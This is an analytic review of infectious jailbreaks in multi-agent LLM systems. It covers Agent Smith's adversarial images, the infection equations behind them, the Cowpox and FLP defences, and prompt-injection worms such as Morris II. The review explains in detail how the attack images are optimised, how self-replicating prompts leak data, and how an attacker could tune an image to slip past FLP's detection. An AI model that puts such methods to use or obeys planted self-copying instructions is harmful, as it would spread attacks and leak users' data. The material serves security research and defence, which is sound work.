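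Tan and colleagues report that some pairs of image and text also worked on sheep agents that were not used in the optimisation, but they give examples rather than a success rate. The attack also stops at the sheep. It would spread further only if the sheep passed the image to a third agent, and that agent passed it to a fourth.

### A population that chats in pairs

In the *Agent Smith* simulation, every agent passes images on. Most of the agents run on LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. Each agent's role description combines a name from a list of real names with traits, such as species and hobby, from characters in the video game Animal Crossing. Each agent also has a text history of its last three exchanges and an album that holds ten images. When either is full, a new item replaces the oldest.

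In every round, the software splits the agents at random into questioners and answerers, and pairs them off. Each pair then has one short chat:

1. The questioner writes a plan, which is a sentence or two about the image it would like to discuss.
2. Its retrieval module uses CLIP to compare the plan with all ten images in the album and picks the closest.
3. The questioner writes a question about that image, and sends the question and the image to the answerer.
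4. The answerer writes an answer.
5. Both agents store the question and answer in their histories. The answerer also stores the image in its album.

Images therefore travel in one direction only, from questioner to answerer. The attacker places his image in one agent's album before the first round and does nothing after that. For the attack to work perfectly, the image has to meet three conditions:

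- The retrieval module picks it from any album that contains it, whatever the plan.
- A questioner that processes it writes the attacker's harmful sentence as its question, whatever its history.
- An answerer that processes it writes the attacker's harmful sentence as its answer, whatever its history.

Only the retrieval condition makes the image spread. Agents in the simulation never decide whether to forward an image. A questioner always sends the one it retrieved, so the researchers could measure the chance of transmission as the retrieval success rate. *Cowpox* (2025), which proposes a defence, says the harmful output also helps the image spread. It might do so indirectly, because each plan draws on the agent's history, which soon fills with the attacker's sentence.

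### Making one image work in any conversation

The attacker can't know in advance which conversations his image will enter, so he has to optimise it over a sample. The researchers ran 64 agents for 32 rounds with no attack, which produced 1,024 chats. They optimised the image on 512 of these and kept the rest for checking it. The quantity they minimised has a term for each condition:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_Q + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_A$$

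$\mathcal{L}_R$ is the negative average CLIP similarity between the image and the sampled plans, so lower is better. $\mathcal{L}_Q$ and $\mathcal{L}_A$ measure how improbable the attacker's sentence is as a question and as an answer, respectively, averaged over its tokens.

To be retrieved every time, the image has to match every plan better than the nine others in the album do, so a high average similarity isn't enough. The researchers therefore saved a version every ten passes through the data and, among those that produced the sentence reliably enough, chose the one with the highest worst-case similarity. More optimisation could make the image spread less. In one preliminary comparison, the image from pass 50 had infected 85 percent of agents by round 16, while the image from pass 100 had infected only 66 percent, presumably because the later image had overfitted to the sampled chats.

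Two kinds of attack alter the images. A pixel attack changes every colour value by up to 8 or 16 steps out of 255. A border attack changes only a frame 6 or 8 pixels wide, but can use any colours there. The 6-pixel frame takes up about 7 percent of a 336-pixel picture, and a person would probably notice it, though it might pass for decoration.

The target sentences came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful strings. The researchers excluded the few that LLaVA handled unsafely even without an attack, and they counted an agent as infected only if its output matched the target exactly.

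### The infection equation

Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the image in their albums. Two rates determine how $c$ changes: $\beta$, the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to an answerer without it, and $\gamma$, the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round.

A population of $N$ agents has $N/2$ chats per round. The chance that a chat pairs a carrier as questioner with a non-carrier as answerer is $c(1-c)$, and the image then crosses with probability $\beta$. On average, a round therefore creates $\tfrac{N}{2}\beta c(1-c)$ new carriers. Dividing by $N$ gives the gain in $c$, and the loss is $\gamma c$:

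$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{\beta c_t(1-c_t)}{2} - \gamma c_t$$

If the rounds are treated as continuous time, this becomes

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

While the image is rare, $1-c$ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly $(\beta/2 - \gamma)\,c$. The number of carriers then grows exponentially if $\beta$ is greater than $2\gamma$. Growth slows as carriers increasingly meet other carriers, and it stops when gains equal losses. Setting $\beta(1-c)/2 = \gamma$ gives the level at which the infection settles:

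$$c^{*} = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

If $\beta \le 2\gamma$, there is no such level above zero, and the image dies out no matter how many agents carried it at the start. A defence that reliably keeps $\beta \le 2\gamma$ will therefore end the outbreak, but the equation doesn't show how to build one.

With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, the share of carriers settles at $1 - 0.2/0.8$, or 75 percent. Carriers do not always produce the harmful sentence. If 95 percent of them do in each round, the infection ratio settles at about 71 percent.

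Solving the equation for an outbreak that starts with one agent gives the number of rounds $T$ needed to reach a share $c_T$:

$$T = \frac{2}{\beta - 2\gamma}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{c_T(\beta-2\gamma)}{\beta - 2\gamma - c_T\beta}\right]$$

In the best case for the attacker, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$. Reaching 90 percent of a million agents then takes $2(\ln 10^6 + \ln 9)$ rounds, or about 32. Reaching 90 percent of a billion takes only about 14 more rounds, since $2\ln 1000 \approx 13.8$.

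These figures are slightly too low because the chats happen in whole rounds. Half the carriers are questioners in any round, so a rare image multiplies by at most 1.5 per round on average. In the continuous equation, new carriers can infect others within the same round, so the factor is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. Calculating the spread round by round gives 38 rounds for a million agents and about 17 more for a billion. The number of rounds still grows logarithmically with the number of agents.

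Without a defense, $\gamma$ depends mostly on album size. An agent answers in about half the rounds and stores one image each time, so an image stays in a ten-image album for about 20 rounds, and $\gamma$ is about 0.05. In that time the agent asks about ten questions, so it infects about ten others if retrieval never fails. In general, a carrier infects about $\beta/2\gamma$ others before losing the image, and the threshold for an outbreak is where this number equals one. With a ten-image album, retrieval would have to fail nine times out of ten for the outbreak to die out.

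### What happened to 256 agents

The main experiments started with one carrier among 256 agents. The agents had roles and albums that the attacker had not used to build the image. The researchers ran low-diversity chats, in which replies were short and similar, and high-diversity chats, in which agents were told to behave as their characters and gave longer, more varied replies. The table gives the share of agents that produced the attacker's sentence in the round shown, averaged over five target sentences.

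| Change to the image | Chats | Round 8 | Round 16 | Round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel border | Low diversity | 14.1% | 90.6% | 99.1% |
| 6-pixel border | High diversity | 9.5% | 81.5% | 98.1% |
| All pixels, up to 16 steps | Low diversity | 14.1% | 90.6% | 99.2% |
| All pixels, up to 16 steps | High diversity | 10.5% | 82.4% | 98.8% |

Varied conversation delayed the outbreak by a round or two but did not stop it. For comparison, an attacker who had to jailbreak one agent per round would have reached 32 of the 256 agents after 32 rounds.

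In low-diversity chats, all four versions of the image tested had infected the same share of agents at least once: 23.05 percent by round 8, 93.75 percent by round 16 and 99.61 percent by round 24. Such exact agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The runs probably used the same sequence of random pairings and had so few failed retrievals that only the pairings limited the spread. If so, the averages show that the images were reliable but reveal little about how much an outbreak depends on which agents happen to be paired.

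The researchers varied the album size from two images to ten, using the 6-pixel border and high-diversity chats. By round 16, 54 percent of agents were producing the sentence with albums of two, 88 percent with albums of six and 78 percent with albums of ten. The middle size suited the attacker best because a small album loses the adversarial image quickly, while a large one contains more images that could be retrieved instead.

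The small album also shows that the equation underestimates how entrenched an outbreak becomes. By the same reasoning as before, an album of two gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.25, so the infection should settle at 50 percent at most, but it passed 90 percent by about round 23. The equation treats $\gamma$ as constant. Once the image is common, though, the picture that pushes it out of an album is usually another copy of it, so agents hardly ever lose it for good. The equation is still a fair guide to whether an outbreak starts.

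Lengthening the text history from 3 exchanges to 15 made little difference.

**Damage to the image.** Systems often resize or compress the images they store. The researchers tested random resizing, mirror-flipping and JPEG compression, and the infection still climbed to about 90 percent before it began to fluctuate. However, they had designed the image to withstand these kinds of damage and allowed larger changes to it, either a 16-pixel border or 32 steps per colour value. The test shows that an attacker can prepare for ordinary image processing, but not how an unprepared image would fare.

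Some high-diversity runs failed when borders were narrower than 6 pixels or changes were smaller than 8 steps per colour value. The researchers examined three of these runs and found that the image had kept spreading at a high rate, but agents had swapped a word in the target sentence for a similar one or added an irrelevant remark, so their outputs did not count as exact matches. When the researchers accepted any output that overlapped substantially with the target, the outbreaks looked much less like failures.

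A defender who counts harmful outputs can miss an outbreak, because an image could sit in nearly every agent's album and cause little visible harm until a conversation topic triggered it.

The researchers also tried a population in which half the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, another open model of the same size. The image infected almost all of both groups. The researchers had optimised it on both models, so the result doesn't show that an image optimised on one model would work on the other. Mixing models protects a population only if the attacker doesn't know, or can't obtain, one of them.

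In one run, the target output was a function call written in JSON, the structured text that agent software commonly parses as an instruction to run a tool. Almost every agent produced it before round 24. The function was a placeholder that only printed a message, so nothing harmful happened. But software accepts such a line only if it is exactly right, and the image made agents with different roles and histories produce it exactly. This is more worrying than agents repeating an offensive sentence, because an agent with a real tool of that name would have run it.

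### Why plain instructions infected nobody

The researchers also tried two attacks that need no optimisation. In one, they wrote text on an image instructing the agent to select that image and repeat a harmful sentence. In the other, they planted a persuasive chat record in one agent's text history. Neither attack infected any agent, including the first.

Written instructions may still be able to spread from agent to agent. LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, may have been too weak to follow them. The idea for the image with written instructions came from GPT-4V, which had obeyed text in pictures. Any protection that comes from failing to understand an attack disappears as models improve.

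The simulation also put text attacks at a disadvantage. Every agent chats in every round and keeps only its last three exchanges, so a planted text record has three rounds to copy itself before it is dropped, compared with about 20 for an image. A hand-written instruction is also less likely than an optimised image to make an agent produce a sentence word for word, and only exact matches counted as success. Self-copying text has done far better against email assistants with longer memories.

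### One million agents

The paper's title claims that a single image can jailbreak one million agents. The paper describes an attacker who feeds the image to one randomly chosen agent, and it reports that nearly all the agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds.

In the experiment as described, however, the researchers put the same image into the albums of 1,024 agents at the start to save computing time. Running 32 rounds with a million agents kept eight data-centre graphics processors busy for nearly a month.

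In the attacker's best case, the round-by-round version of the infection equation predicts that an outbreak starting with one agent in 1,024 will reach 96.25 percent of agents by round 22, close to the measured 96.23 percent. For an outbreak starting with one agent in a million, the same calculation gives less than 1 percent at round 22 and under a quarter at round 31, so the curve in the figure can't have come from a single agent.

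The researchers also ran two smaller populations, with 16 carriers among 16,384 agents and 128 among 131,072. At round 22, their infection rates were 95.03 and 96.02 percent. All three populations began with one carrier per 1,024 agents, and in a large, randomly mixed population only that share matters. Enlarging the population and the number of carriers together is therefore much like repeating a 1,024-agent experiment many times. The largest population in which the paper shows an outbreak from one agent also had 1,024 agents.

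The claim about one agent is therefore an extrapolation, but it is sound under the simulation's rules. Going from one carrier to 1,024 should take about 17 more rounds. The main risk for the attacker is that the first carrier loses the image before passing it on. With an album of ten images, this happens if the agent answers ten times before asking a question, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

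Later work tends to repeat the main result without this detail. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) presents it as an empirical demonstration that one image injected into one agent jailbreaks over a million others.

### What the simulation takes for granted

The number of seeded agents matters less than some other assumptions. Random pairing makes the spread so fast because a new carrier will almost certainly meet agents that don't have the image yet. If each agent passed its work only to the next one in a chain, the image could advance by at most one agent per round, so reaching a million agents would take about a million rounds. In groups whose members mostly talk to the same few colleagues, the speed would fall somewhere in between, because carriers would often chat with agents that already have the image.

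In a small team, whether agents forward image files matters much more than the growth rate. The six agents at the purchasing desk are connected in a star, at most two messages apart, so an image that every agent forwarded would reach all of them almost at once. In the simulation, the rules made every questioner send an image in every round. A web reader that reports prices in text sends no images, but a planted image could still reach every agent through a shared image memory.

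The attacker also had the weights of the multimodal model and the CLIP encoders, the system prompts, and hundreds of sample chats from a similar population of agents. The attacker could add images to one agent's album, which is perhaps the easiest requirement to meet if agents save pictures from the web. Having fewer sample chats made the image less effective but still dangerous. Without the model's weights, the attacker would have to rely on an image made using other models transferring to this one, and Schaeffer and colleagues' results on transfer conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues.

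The retrieval module complicates this because it is a separate program with its own weights. A company could run its agents on a closed model but search its image store with an open encoder such as CLIP. An attacker could then build an image that is retrieved every time and spreads from album to album, even if they couldn't jailbreak the closed model. By itself, such an image would only crowd out more useful ones, which is closer to sabotage than to a jailbreak. But the attacker could also use it to reliably deliver anything else that fits in the picture, such as written instructions.

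The agents in *Agent Smith* always picked the most probable next token. Aichberger and colleagues' patches worked less often when the model sampled from its full range of probabilities, and such sampling would probably also make the agents in *Agent Smith* produce the attacker's exact sentences less often. It would have less effect on the image's spread, because retrieving the image requires only a plan that falls roughly within the range the attacker sampled.

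### Newer models

All the models in the original experiments date from 2023. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) reran the attack as a baseline for a defence in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, using 128 agents, four of which carried the image at the start. They used the two older models and two open models from 2024, InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

With no defence, every agent was infected at least once by round 24 on all four models. On LLaVA-1.5, 53 percent of agents produced the harmful output in round 8, close to the 51 percent that the infection equation predicts for a perfect image with that starting share. Qwen2-VL was slightly more resistant, with 41 percent in round 8 and a peak of 91 percent.

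The InternVL2 result is less certain. Its infection figures are identical to InstructBLIP's in every column, with no defence and with *Cowpox*, so one set was probably copied over the other by mistake. Qwen2-VL is therefore the only newer model whose figures are clearly its own.

As in the original study, Ma and colleagues gave all the agents in each population the same model and assumed an attacker with white-box access. They show that the attack is not specific to LLaVA-1.5, but leave open whether it works on larger models, or on closed models whose weights the attacker can't obtain.

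No replication appears to have been published on any model released in 2025 or 2026, though one could easily go unnoticed in a literature growing this fast. Zhang and colleagues built images that jailbreak Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, but nobody seems to have shown that such an image can also be retrieved from an album of many images and keep working as it passes through hundreds of different conversations.

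## Two defences against spreading images

*Agent Smith* described when an outbreak dies out, but left open how to build a defence that achieves this. Researchers have since proposed two defences for the same simulated population of chatting agents. *Cowpox* releases a second image, a cure, which agents retrieve in preference to the harmful one. In Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), by Ma and colleagues, each agent inspects its own album and deletes the harmful image.

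Cowpox is meant for a defender who controls only a few agents in a large population, such as one spread across other people's phones and cars. FLP doesn't require access to any model's weights, but every agent has to run it.

### A cure made from the attack

A Cowpox agent chats like any other, except that a language model checks its answers for harmful content. If the checker flags an answer, the agent builds a cure, which replaces the suspicious image in its album. The cure then spreads from questioner to answerer, as the harmful image did.

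The attacker's image has to win the retrieval contest and also make the model write a particular sentence. The cure only has to win the contest, specifically for the plans that agents write when their histories contain the harmful sentence. The researchers tried two ways of making one:

- **From the attacker's image.** The defender adjusts its pixels until it matches those plans better than before. The researchers first added a term that pushes the model away from the harmful sentence, but found they could usually drop it, because enough optimisation for retrieval overwrote the attack anyway.
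- **From a harmless image.** The defender takes the best-matching harmless picture from its records and raises its similarity both to those plans and to its own caption, so that it still behaves like a normal picture at other times.

The first method also recovers much of the original picture if the attacker started from a useful one. The researchers attacked and then cured 200 images, and compared agents' answers about each version with their answers about the originals. On a scale of word overlap from 0 to 1, the answers scored 0.82 to 0.87 for the cured images and about 0.01 for the attacked ones.

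The checker, LLaVA-1.5 answering yes or no, is weak. It judged 84.7 percent of test outputs correctly, or 89.1 percent when it had three tries and a single yes was enough to flag the output. The researchers argue that this weakness matters little because a Cowpox agent will usually encounter the harmful image several times, and one detection is enough to start a cure.

### When the cure outruns the infection

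Let $i$ be the share of infected agents, $k$ the share of cured agents and $s$ the share that are neither. Four probabilities describe what happens when a questioner passes its image to an answerer:

- $\beta$: an infected questioner infects an agent that has neither image.
- $\delta$: a cured questioner gives the cure to an agent that has neither.
- $\epsilon$: a cured questioner cures an infected agent.
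- $\eta$: an infected questioner reinfects a cured agent.

On average, the shares then change in each round as follows:

$$i_{t+1} = i_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\beta\, i_t s_t + \eta\, i_t k_t - \epsilon\, i_t k_t\right)$$

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta\, k_t s_t + \epsilon\, i_t k_t - \eta\, i_t k_t\right)$$

If the cure converts infected agents faster than the harmful image converts cured ones ($\epsilon > \eta$), the cured share rises in every round until it reaches 100 percent. The cure converts agents faster if it scores higher in retrieval on average. The proof assumes that agents don't lose images by chance, but in a real album both images eventually drop out.

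The condition guarantees the outbreak's final outcome but doesn't limit how many agents are infected before then. Suppose 60 percent of agents are infected and 20 percent cured, with $\beta = \delta = \epsilon = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.1$. After one round, the cured share rises to 25.8 percent, but the infected share also rises slightly, to 60.6 percent. The infected share falls to 58.4 percent in the next round.

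A cured agent may still have the harmful image in its album, ranked below the cure, until newer images push it out.

### Four defenders among 128 agents

The main tests used 128 agents running on LLaVA-1.5, four of which the defender controlled. The table shows the share of agents that behaved harmfully when the defender made cures from the attacker's image.

| Change to the harmful image | Peak, no defence | Peak, Cowpox | Round 50, no defence | Round 50, Cowpox |
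|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel border | 99.2% | 74.2% | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| 8-pixel border | 99.2% | 75.8% | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| All pixels, up to 8 steps | 99.2% | 55.5% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| All pixels, up to 16 steps | 100% | 68.8% | 93.8% | 2.3% |

Cures made from harmless images did about as well. The recovery is impressive for so few defenders, but it comes late. By round 32, between 84 and 92 percent of agents had been infected at least once. A late cure still helps a lot if an infected agent only repeats an offensive sentence, but an agent that can send out a company's contracts may leak them in a single infected round.

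Some of the early figures are unreliable. For two of the attacks tested without a defence, the results list 60.94 percent of agents as infected in round 16 but only 43.75 percent as ever infected by then, which is impossible. The gap at round 50 is far too large for an error like that to explain.

As the number of Cowpox agents rose from one to 16, the peak fell from 100 percent to nearly 40 percent, because one of them met the harmful image sooner. The cure also worked almost as well in a population with two multimodal models and two retrieval encoders. The attacker's image did worse there because it had to work on all the models and encoders, while the cure only had to work on the encoders.

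### Practice chats inside one agent

FLP tries to catch the image before the agent passes it on. It relies on a side effect of the attack, which is that an infected agent keeps picking the same image and writing the same thing. Each agent goes through these steps:

1. It draws several personas, each with a name, gender and personality, from a fixed pool, and pairs them off. The default is four personas.
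2. It simulates chats between them. One persona writes a plan, retrieves an image from the agent's real album and asks a question, and the other answers. No other agent receives any of this.
3. The software measures how varied the retrieved images are and how varied the chats are in meaning. It treats the agent as infected only if both measures are low.
4. It compares the meaning of the chats with the previous check. A sharp change suggests that the image has just arrived, so the software deletes the newest item from the album and from the chat history. If there is little change, the image has probably been there for a while, and the software searches the album for it.

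The measure of image variety is retrieval entropy. If $P(I)$ is the share of simulated chats that retrieved image $I$, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_I P(I)\ln P(I).$$

It is zero if every chat retrieves the same image, and it rises as the choices spread out. Suppose an agent simulates eight chats. In a healthy agent, three images might come up twice each and two others once each:

$$E = 3 \times \tfrac{2}{8}\ln\tfrac{8}{2} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{8}\ln 8 \approx 1.56$$

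In an infected agent, the harmful image might come up seven times and some other image once:

$$E = \tfrac{7}{8}\ln\tfrac{8}{7} + \tfrac{1}{8}\ln 8 \approx 0.38$$

Variety in meaning is one minus the average similarity between pairs of chats. Ma and colleagues set the cut-off for each measure from the scores of healthy populations.

The check works better with different personas because a single character would tend to have similar chats even with a clean album. It caught 95.4 percent of infected agents when the personas differed, but only 22.9 percent when they were all identical.

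### Halving the album

The search for an older image runs the same check on smaller and smaller groups of images. It keeps any group that passes, splits any group that fails, and deletes a failing group once it has three images or fewer. Suppose the harmful image is number 7 in an album of ten:

1. Images 1 to 10 fail, so the search splits them into 1 to 5 and 6 to 10.
2. Images 1 to 5 pass, and the agent keeps them.
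3. Images 6 to 10 fail, so the search splits them into 6 and 7, and 8 to 10.
4. Images 6 and 7 fail, and the agent deletes both.
5. Images 8 to 10 pass, and the agent keeps them.

Five checks have removed the harmful image and one harmless one. If the harmful image had been number 9, the agent would have lost two harmless images.

Ma and colleagues tested the clean-up on 1,000 agents, of which 40 percent had two harmful images, 40 percent had one and 20 percent had none. It removed 97.7 percent of the harmful images and kept 80.6 percent of the harmless ones. With albums of ten, even a search that classified every group correctly would keep only about 80 percent of the harmless images, so nearly all of the loss comes from deleting images in groups of two or three. Deleting the newer half of the album removed only 51.7 percent of the harmful images.

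### Results, false alarms and cost

The main test used 128 LLaVA-1.5-7B agents, four of them carriers at the start, and ran for 64 rounds. Ma and colleagues tried eight versions of the attack. They report that FLP cut the peak share of agents ever infected from over 95 percent to at most 5.47 percent, or seven agents. In that worst case, the image still spread to at least three agents that had not started with it.

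Against most versions of the attack, no agent was infected, because FLP had deleted all four copies before the first chat. Those runs show that FLP can find a known attack in four albums, but they don't test how well it works during an outbreak. In more informative runs that started with up to 32 carriers, FLP brought infections back to zero within two or three rounds. It also prevented all infections on InternVL2, Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP, though against only one version of the attack.

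Cowpox did much worse in the same tests, with nearly every agent infected at some point, partly because of what the tests measured. Cowpox can't start a cure until the image reaches one of its agents, so it will always do badly on a count of agents ever infected. The results also focus on the first 24 rounds, but in *Cowpox* the infected share didn't fall below 10 percent until around rounds 35 to 40.

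To measure false alarms, Ma and colleagues ran the check on 800 agents. Depending on the attack, it caught 88 to 100 percent of infected agents and wrongly flagged 5.7 to 7.1 percent of healthy ones. They say 70 percent of the agents were infected, but their accuracy and precision figures match these rates only if about 30 percent were.

Real outbreaks start with far fewer carriers. With four carriers among 128 agents, a false alarm rate of 6.7 percent would flag about eight healthy agents per check, so roughly two thirds of the flagged agents would be healthy. The halving search limits the damage because it first rechecks the whole album and deletes nothing if the album passes. A rollback doesn't include a recheck, so a healthy agent that is flagged loses its latest image and exchange.

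Using more personas makes the check more accurate but slower. With four, it caught 90.8 percent of infected agents and took twice as long as with one. With eight, it caught 99.6 percent and took four times as long. These times aren't compared with those of an undefended agent, but counting model calls gives a rough estimate. A chat needs three calls, for the plan, the question and the answer, so an undefended agent averages 1.5 calls per round. Four personas add two simulated chats, or six calls. FLP would therefore multiply the number of calls by at least five, before any halving. Ma and colleagues suggest running the checks while agents are idle, which could work for a phone assistant but less well for agents in constant use.

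### Whether a cure makes every agent alike

Ma and colleagues' main objection to Cowpox is that it replaces one image that every agent retrieves with another. Their argument uses the entropy of all the images retrieved across the population. If $p_h$, $p_i$ and $p_k$ are the shares of healthy, infected and cured agents, and $E_h$, $E_i$ and $E_k$ are the entropies of the images each group retrieves, then

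$$E \le p_h E_h + p_i E_i + p_k E_k + E_{\text{mix}},$$

where $E_{\text{mix}}$ is the entropy of the three shares themselves. As the cure takes over, $p_k$ approaches 1 and every term except $E_k$ disappears. If cured agents nearly always retrieve the cure, $E_k$ is close to zero, so the variety of the whole population must be too. For example, if 90 percent of agents are cured in this way and the other 10 percent are healthy with an entropy of 4, the total can be at most $0.4 + 0.33$, or 0.73. FLP has no cured group, so if it works, the population should go back to its original entropy.

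The inequality is sound, but a lot depends on $E_k$ being close to zero. *Cowpox* describes a cure that outranks other images when the harmful sentence is in the agent's recent history, which holds only three exchanges. Once the sentence drops out, the agent should start retrieving other images again if the cure works as intended.

The measurements suggest that it partly does. Ma and colleagues added up retrieval entropy over the whole run and compared it with the total for a healthy population. By round 64, populations with Cowpox had 41 to 60 percent of the healthy total, compared with 27 to 29 percent for those with no defence. These totals include the early rounds, when the infection itself was reducing variety. Comparing the totals at rounds 32 and 64 puts the second half alone at roughly 30 to 63 percent of the healthy level.

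The text of the chats was less affected. With Cowpox, the chats averaged 0.47 to 0.58 across the attacks on a measure of how varied their meanings were, about the same as the healthy population's 0.51. But their subjects differed from the healthy population's, and more so than under FLP.

FLP doesn't always preserve variety either. On LLaVA-1.5, it kept 100 percent of the healthy entropy at every round reported, a figure so exact that the researchers probably capped it. But on InternVL2, it had kept only 54 percent by round 64, although no agent was ever infected. The paper's discussion of variety gives the averages for the other three models but omits InternVL2.

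*Cowpox* predates this criticism but acknowledges that its agents tend to settle on one or two cures, which can make conversations monotonous. It suggests temporarily switching off retrieval in the defending agents and making each new cure from a different picture. With many cures in circulation, $E_k$ would no longer be close to zero and the entropy argument would be much weaker, but *Cowpox* doesn't test this.

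### Attackers who know the defence

*Cowpox* tests one informed attacker, who obtains the cure, optimises it further until it scores even higher in retrieval and produces the harmful sentence again, and releases the result in round 65. This causes a second outbreak, but with a much lower peak than the first.

They also argue that the defender has a permanent advantage. The attacker's image must be easy to retrieve and also produce the harmful sentence, while the defender's image only has to be easy to retrieve, so for any harmful image there is a cure that scores at least as high on retrieval. This argument applies to the best possible images and doesn't guarantee that the defender will find a cure quickly. An attacker who releases a new image every 60 rounds could cause a new outbreak each time.

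Ma and colleagues didn't test FLP against an attacker who adapts to it. They argue that such an attacker would face a conflict, because an infectious image works by making behaviour repetitive, and FLP detects repetition. But when albums hold ten images, an infectious image can still spread even if it loses most of its retrievals.

Suppose an attacker builds an image that an agent retrieves only half the time. In eight simulated chats, the agent might retrieve it four times, along with four different harmless images. The retrieval entropy would then be about 1.39, much closer to the healthy agent's 1.56 than to the infected agent's 0.38. The chats would also look more varied in meaning, and the attacker has to raise only one of the two measures above its cut-off to escape detection. Even at this lower retrieval rate, each carrier would infect about five others before losing the image if there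 were no defence.

FLP has an advantage here too, because it gets another chance in every round. According to the infection equation, an image that wins half of its retrievals dies out if agents lose it in at least a quarter of rounds. Normal album turnover removes it in about 5 percent of rounds, so FLP would need to find and remove it in only about one round in five. Neither team tested an image built to be retrieved less often, so it is unknown whether FLP could do that. A Cowpox cure would easily beat such an image, but the image would also produce the harmful sentence less often, so the defenders might take longer to start a cure.

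An image that causes harmful answers only when a certain subject comes up could be harder for both defences to detect. Until then, Cowpox would have no harmful answer to flag. FLP would measure low retrieval entropy, but the chats might remain varied enough to pass its other test. Cowpox's checker would probably also miss a harmful answer that looks innocent, such as a false statement that a supplier needs copies of the contracts. FLP might still catch it because the agent would keep repeating it.

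Researchers could test all of this by optimising the attack with the defence switched on. *Mind Viruses* (2026) did this for text that spreads between agents, evolving the text against a warning in the system prompt, and the warning remained effective in the vast majority of cases.

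## Instructions that copy themselves through email and files

The written instructions in *Agent Smith* infected no agents, but text has spread in other experiments, between agents that answer email, process documents or edit files. The attacker doesn't need to compute an image for this. He needs wording that gets an agent both to carry out his task and to pass the instruction on:

1. An agent processes an email, document or file that contains a hidden instruction.
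2. It carries out the task, such as collecting phone numbers from the user's mail.
3. The instruction ends up in something the agent sends or saves, such as a reply.
4. Another agent processes the reply, and the cycle starts again.

A worm is a program that spreads between computers on its own. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) sketched a worm written in ordinary language, an email containing an instruction for an AI assistant to send that same instruction to all the user's contacts. The researchers simulated the mail system by giving the assistant the email and then a list of contacts, and the assistant wrote a copy to each one.

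### Who makes the copy

The model may repeat the instruction word for word, or the software around the model may copy it as part of its normal operation. In *Agent Smith*, the software copied the image from album to album, so the model never had to reproduce it.

Morris II and Prompt Infection, the two best-known text attacks, both need the model to write the planted text out again for the next agent, though storage can keep that text available. *Mind Viruses* is therefore only partly right to group them with *Agent Smith* as attacks in which storage does the copying.

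Training can teach a model not to repeat suspicious instructions, but it can't stop the surrounding software from copying them. Many email programs quote the original message below a reply, so an assistant could ignore a hidden instruction in an email and still send it to a less resistant assistant when it replies.

The attacker can also copy the instructions himself. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that an email to a Gmail user could make Google's Gemini assistant send the subject line of another email to an outside server. The researchers describe a worm only as a possibility: the server could collect the user's contacts in the same way and email them the same attack. This worm would stop spreading if somebody shut down the server.

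### Morris II and the email archive

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a worm for email assistants and named it Morris II, after the first internet worm, the Morris Worm of 1988. They define its central part, the self-replicating prompt, as a text $x$ that makes a model $G$ return both the attacker's payload and $x$ itself, whatever other text $w$ and $y$ surrounds it:

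$$G(w \,\|\, x \,\|\, y) \rightarrow \text{payload} \,\|\, x$$

The text version targets assistants that answer mail automatically and search an archive of old messages for context. Suppose Ann and Ben both use one:

1. The attacker emails Ann. Her software stores the message in the archive, as it does with all her mail.
2. Ben writes to Ann about something else. The retrieval module picks the stored emails most similar to his, and the planted one is among them.
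3. The model writes a reply to Ben that contains the planted text, along with addresses and phone numbers from Ann's mail.
4. Ben's software stores the reply, and his archive now contains the planted text too.

The stolen data goes to Ben, not the attacker. To get it, the attacker could email Ann again and hope her assistant retrieves his earlier email when it replies to him.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, using 50 real emails from one researcher's account. They varied how many emails the retrieval module put into the context, and counted a copy only if it matched the original exactly. The table shows their results for Gemini Pro. The last column shows the calculated rate at which a random email from the 50-message archive would be retrieved.

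| Emails in the context | Planted email retrieved | Text copied and data leaked, once retrieved | Random email retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–30% |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 40–60% |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | 70–100% |

A larger context made retrieval more likely but copying less reliable. The worm therefore spread best at medium context sizes, where Cohen and colleagues estimate that one in every two to five incoming emails would pass it on. GPT-4 also copied the text perfectly when the context was small and less reliably when it was large.

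In the retrieval tests, the planted email came up no more often than a random one would have, and at the largest setting the module retrieved the entire archive. In a mailbox of 5,000 emails, with ten retrieved per search, a random email would come up once in 500 searches on average. To be retrieved more often, a worm would need text that matches what people often write about.

An updated version of the study is a better test. It used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal emails became public after its collapse, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In one configuration, about one in five generated messages infected a new assistant. Cohen (2025) reports in *Here Comes the AI Worm* that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days.

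If both figures describe the same configuration, each assistant sent about 100 messages in that time, all to people with a vulnerable assistant. If only one correspondent in 20 had a vulnerable assistant, those 20 new infections would fall to one, and the worm would barely sustain itself at first. It could still grow later, because an email archive keeps the planted email much longer than a ten-image album keeps an image.

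Cohen and colleagues call the attack "zero-click" because the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes, the application still has to store, retrieve and process the message automatically. It also has to send the reply without the user's approval. Anyone who checked the reply before it went out would see the planted text, which is in plain words.

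### The image version

Another version of Morris II uses a perturbed image. It targets an email client that uses LLaVA to classify each message as spam, one to answer or one to forward, and then acts on the classification. The researchers started with a real Black Friday advertisement that the model classified as spam, then adjusted the pixels of its picture until the model returned "forward" in the format the client expected.

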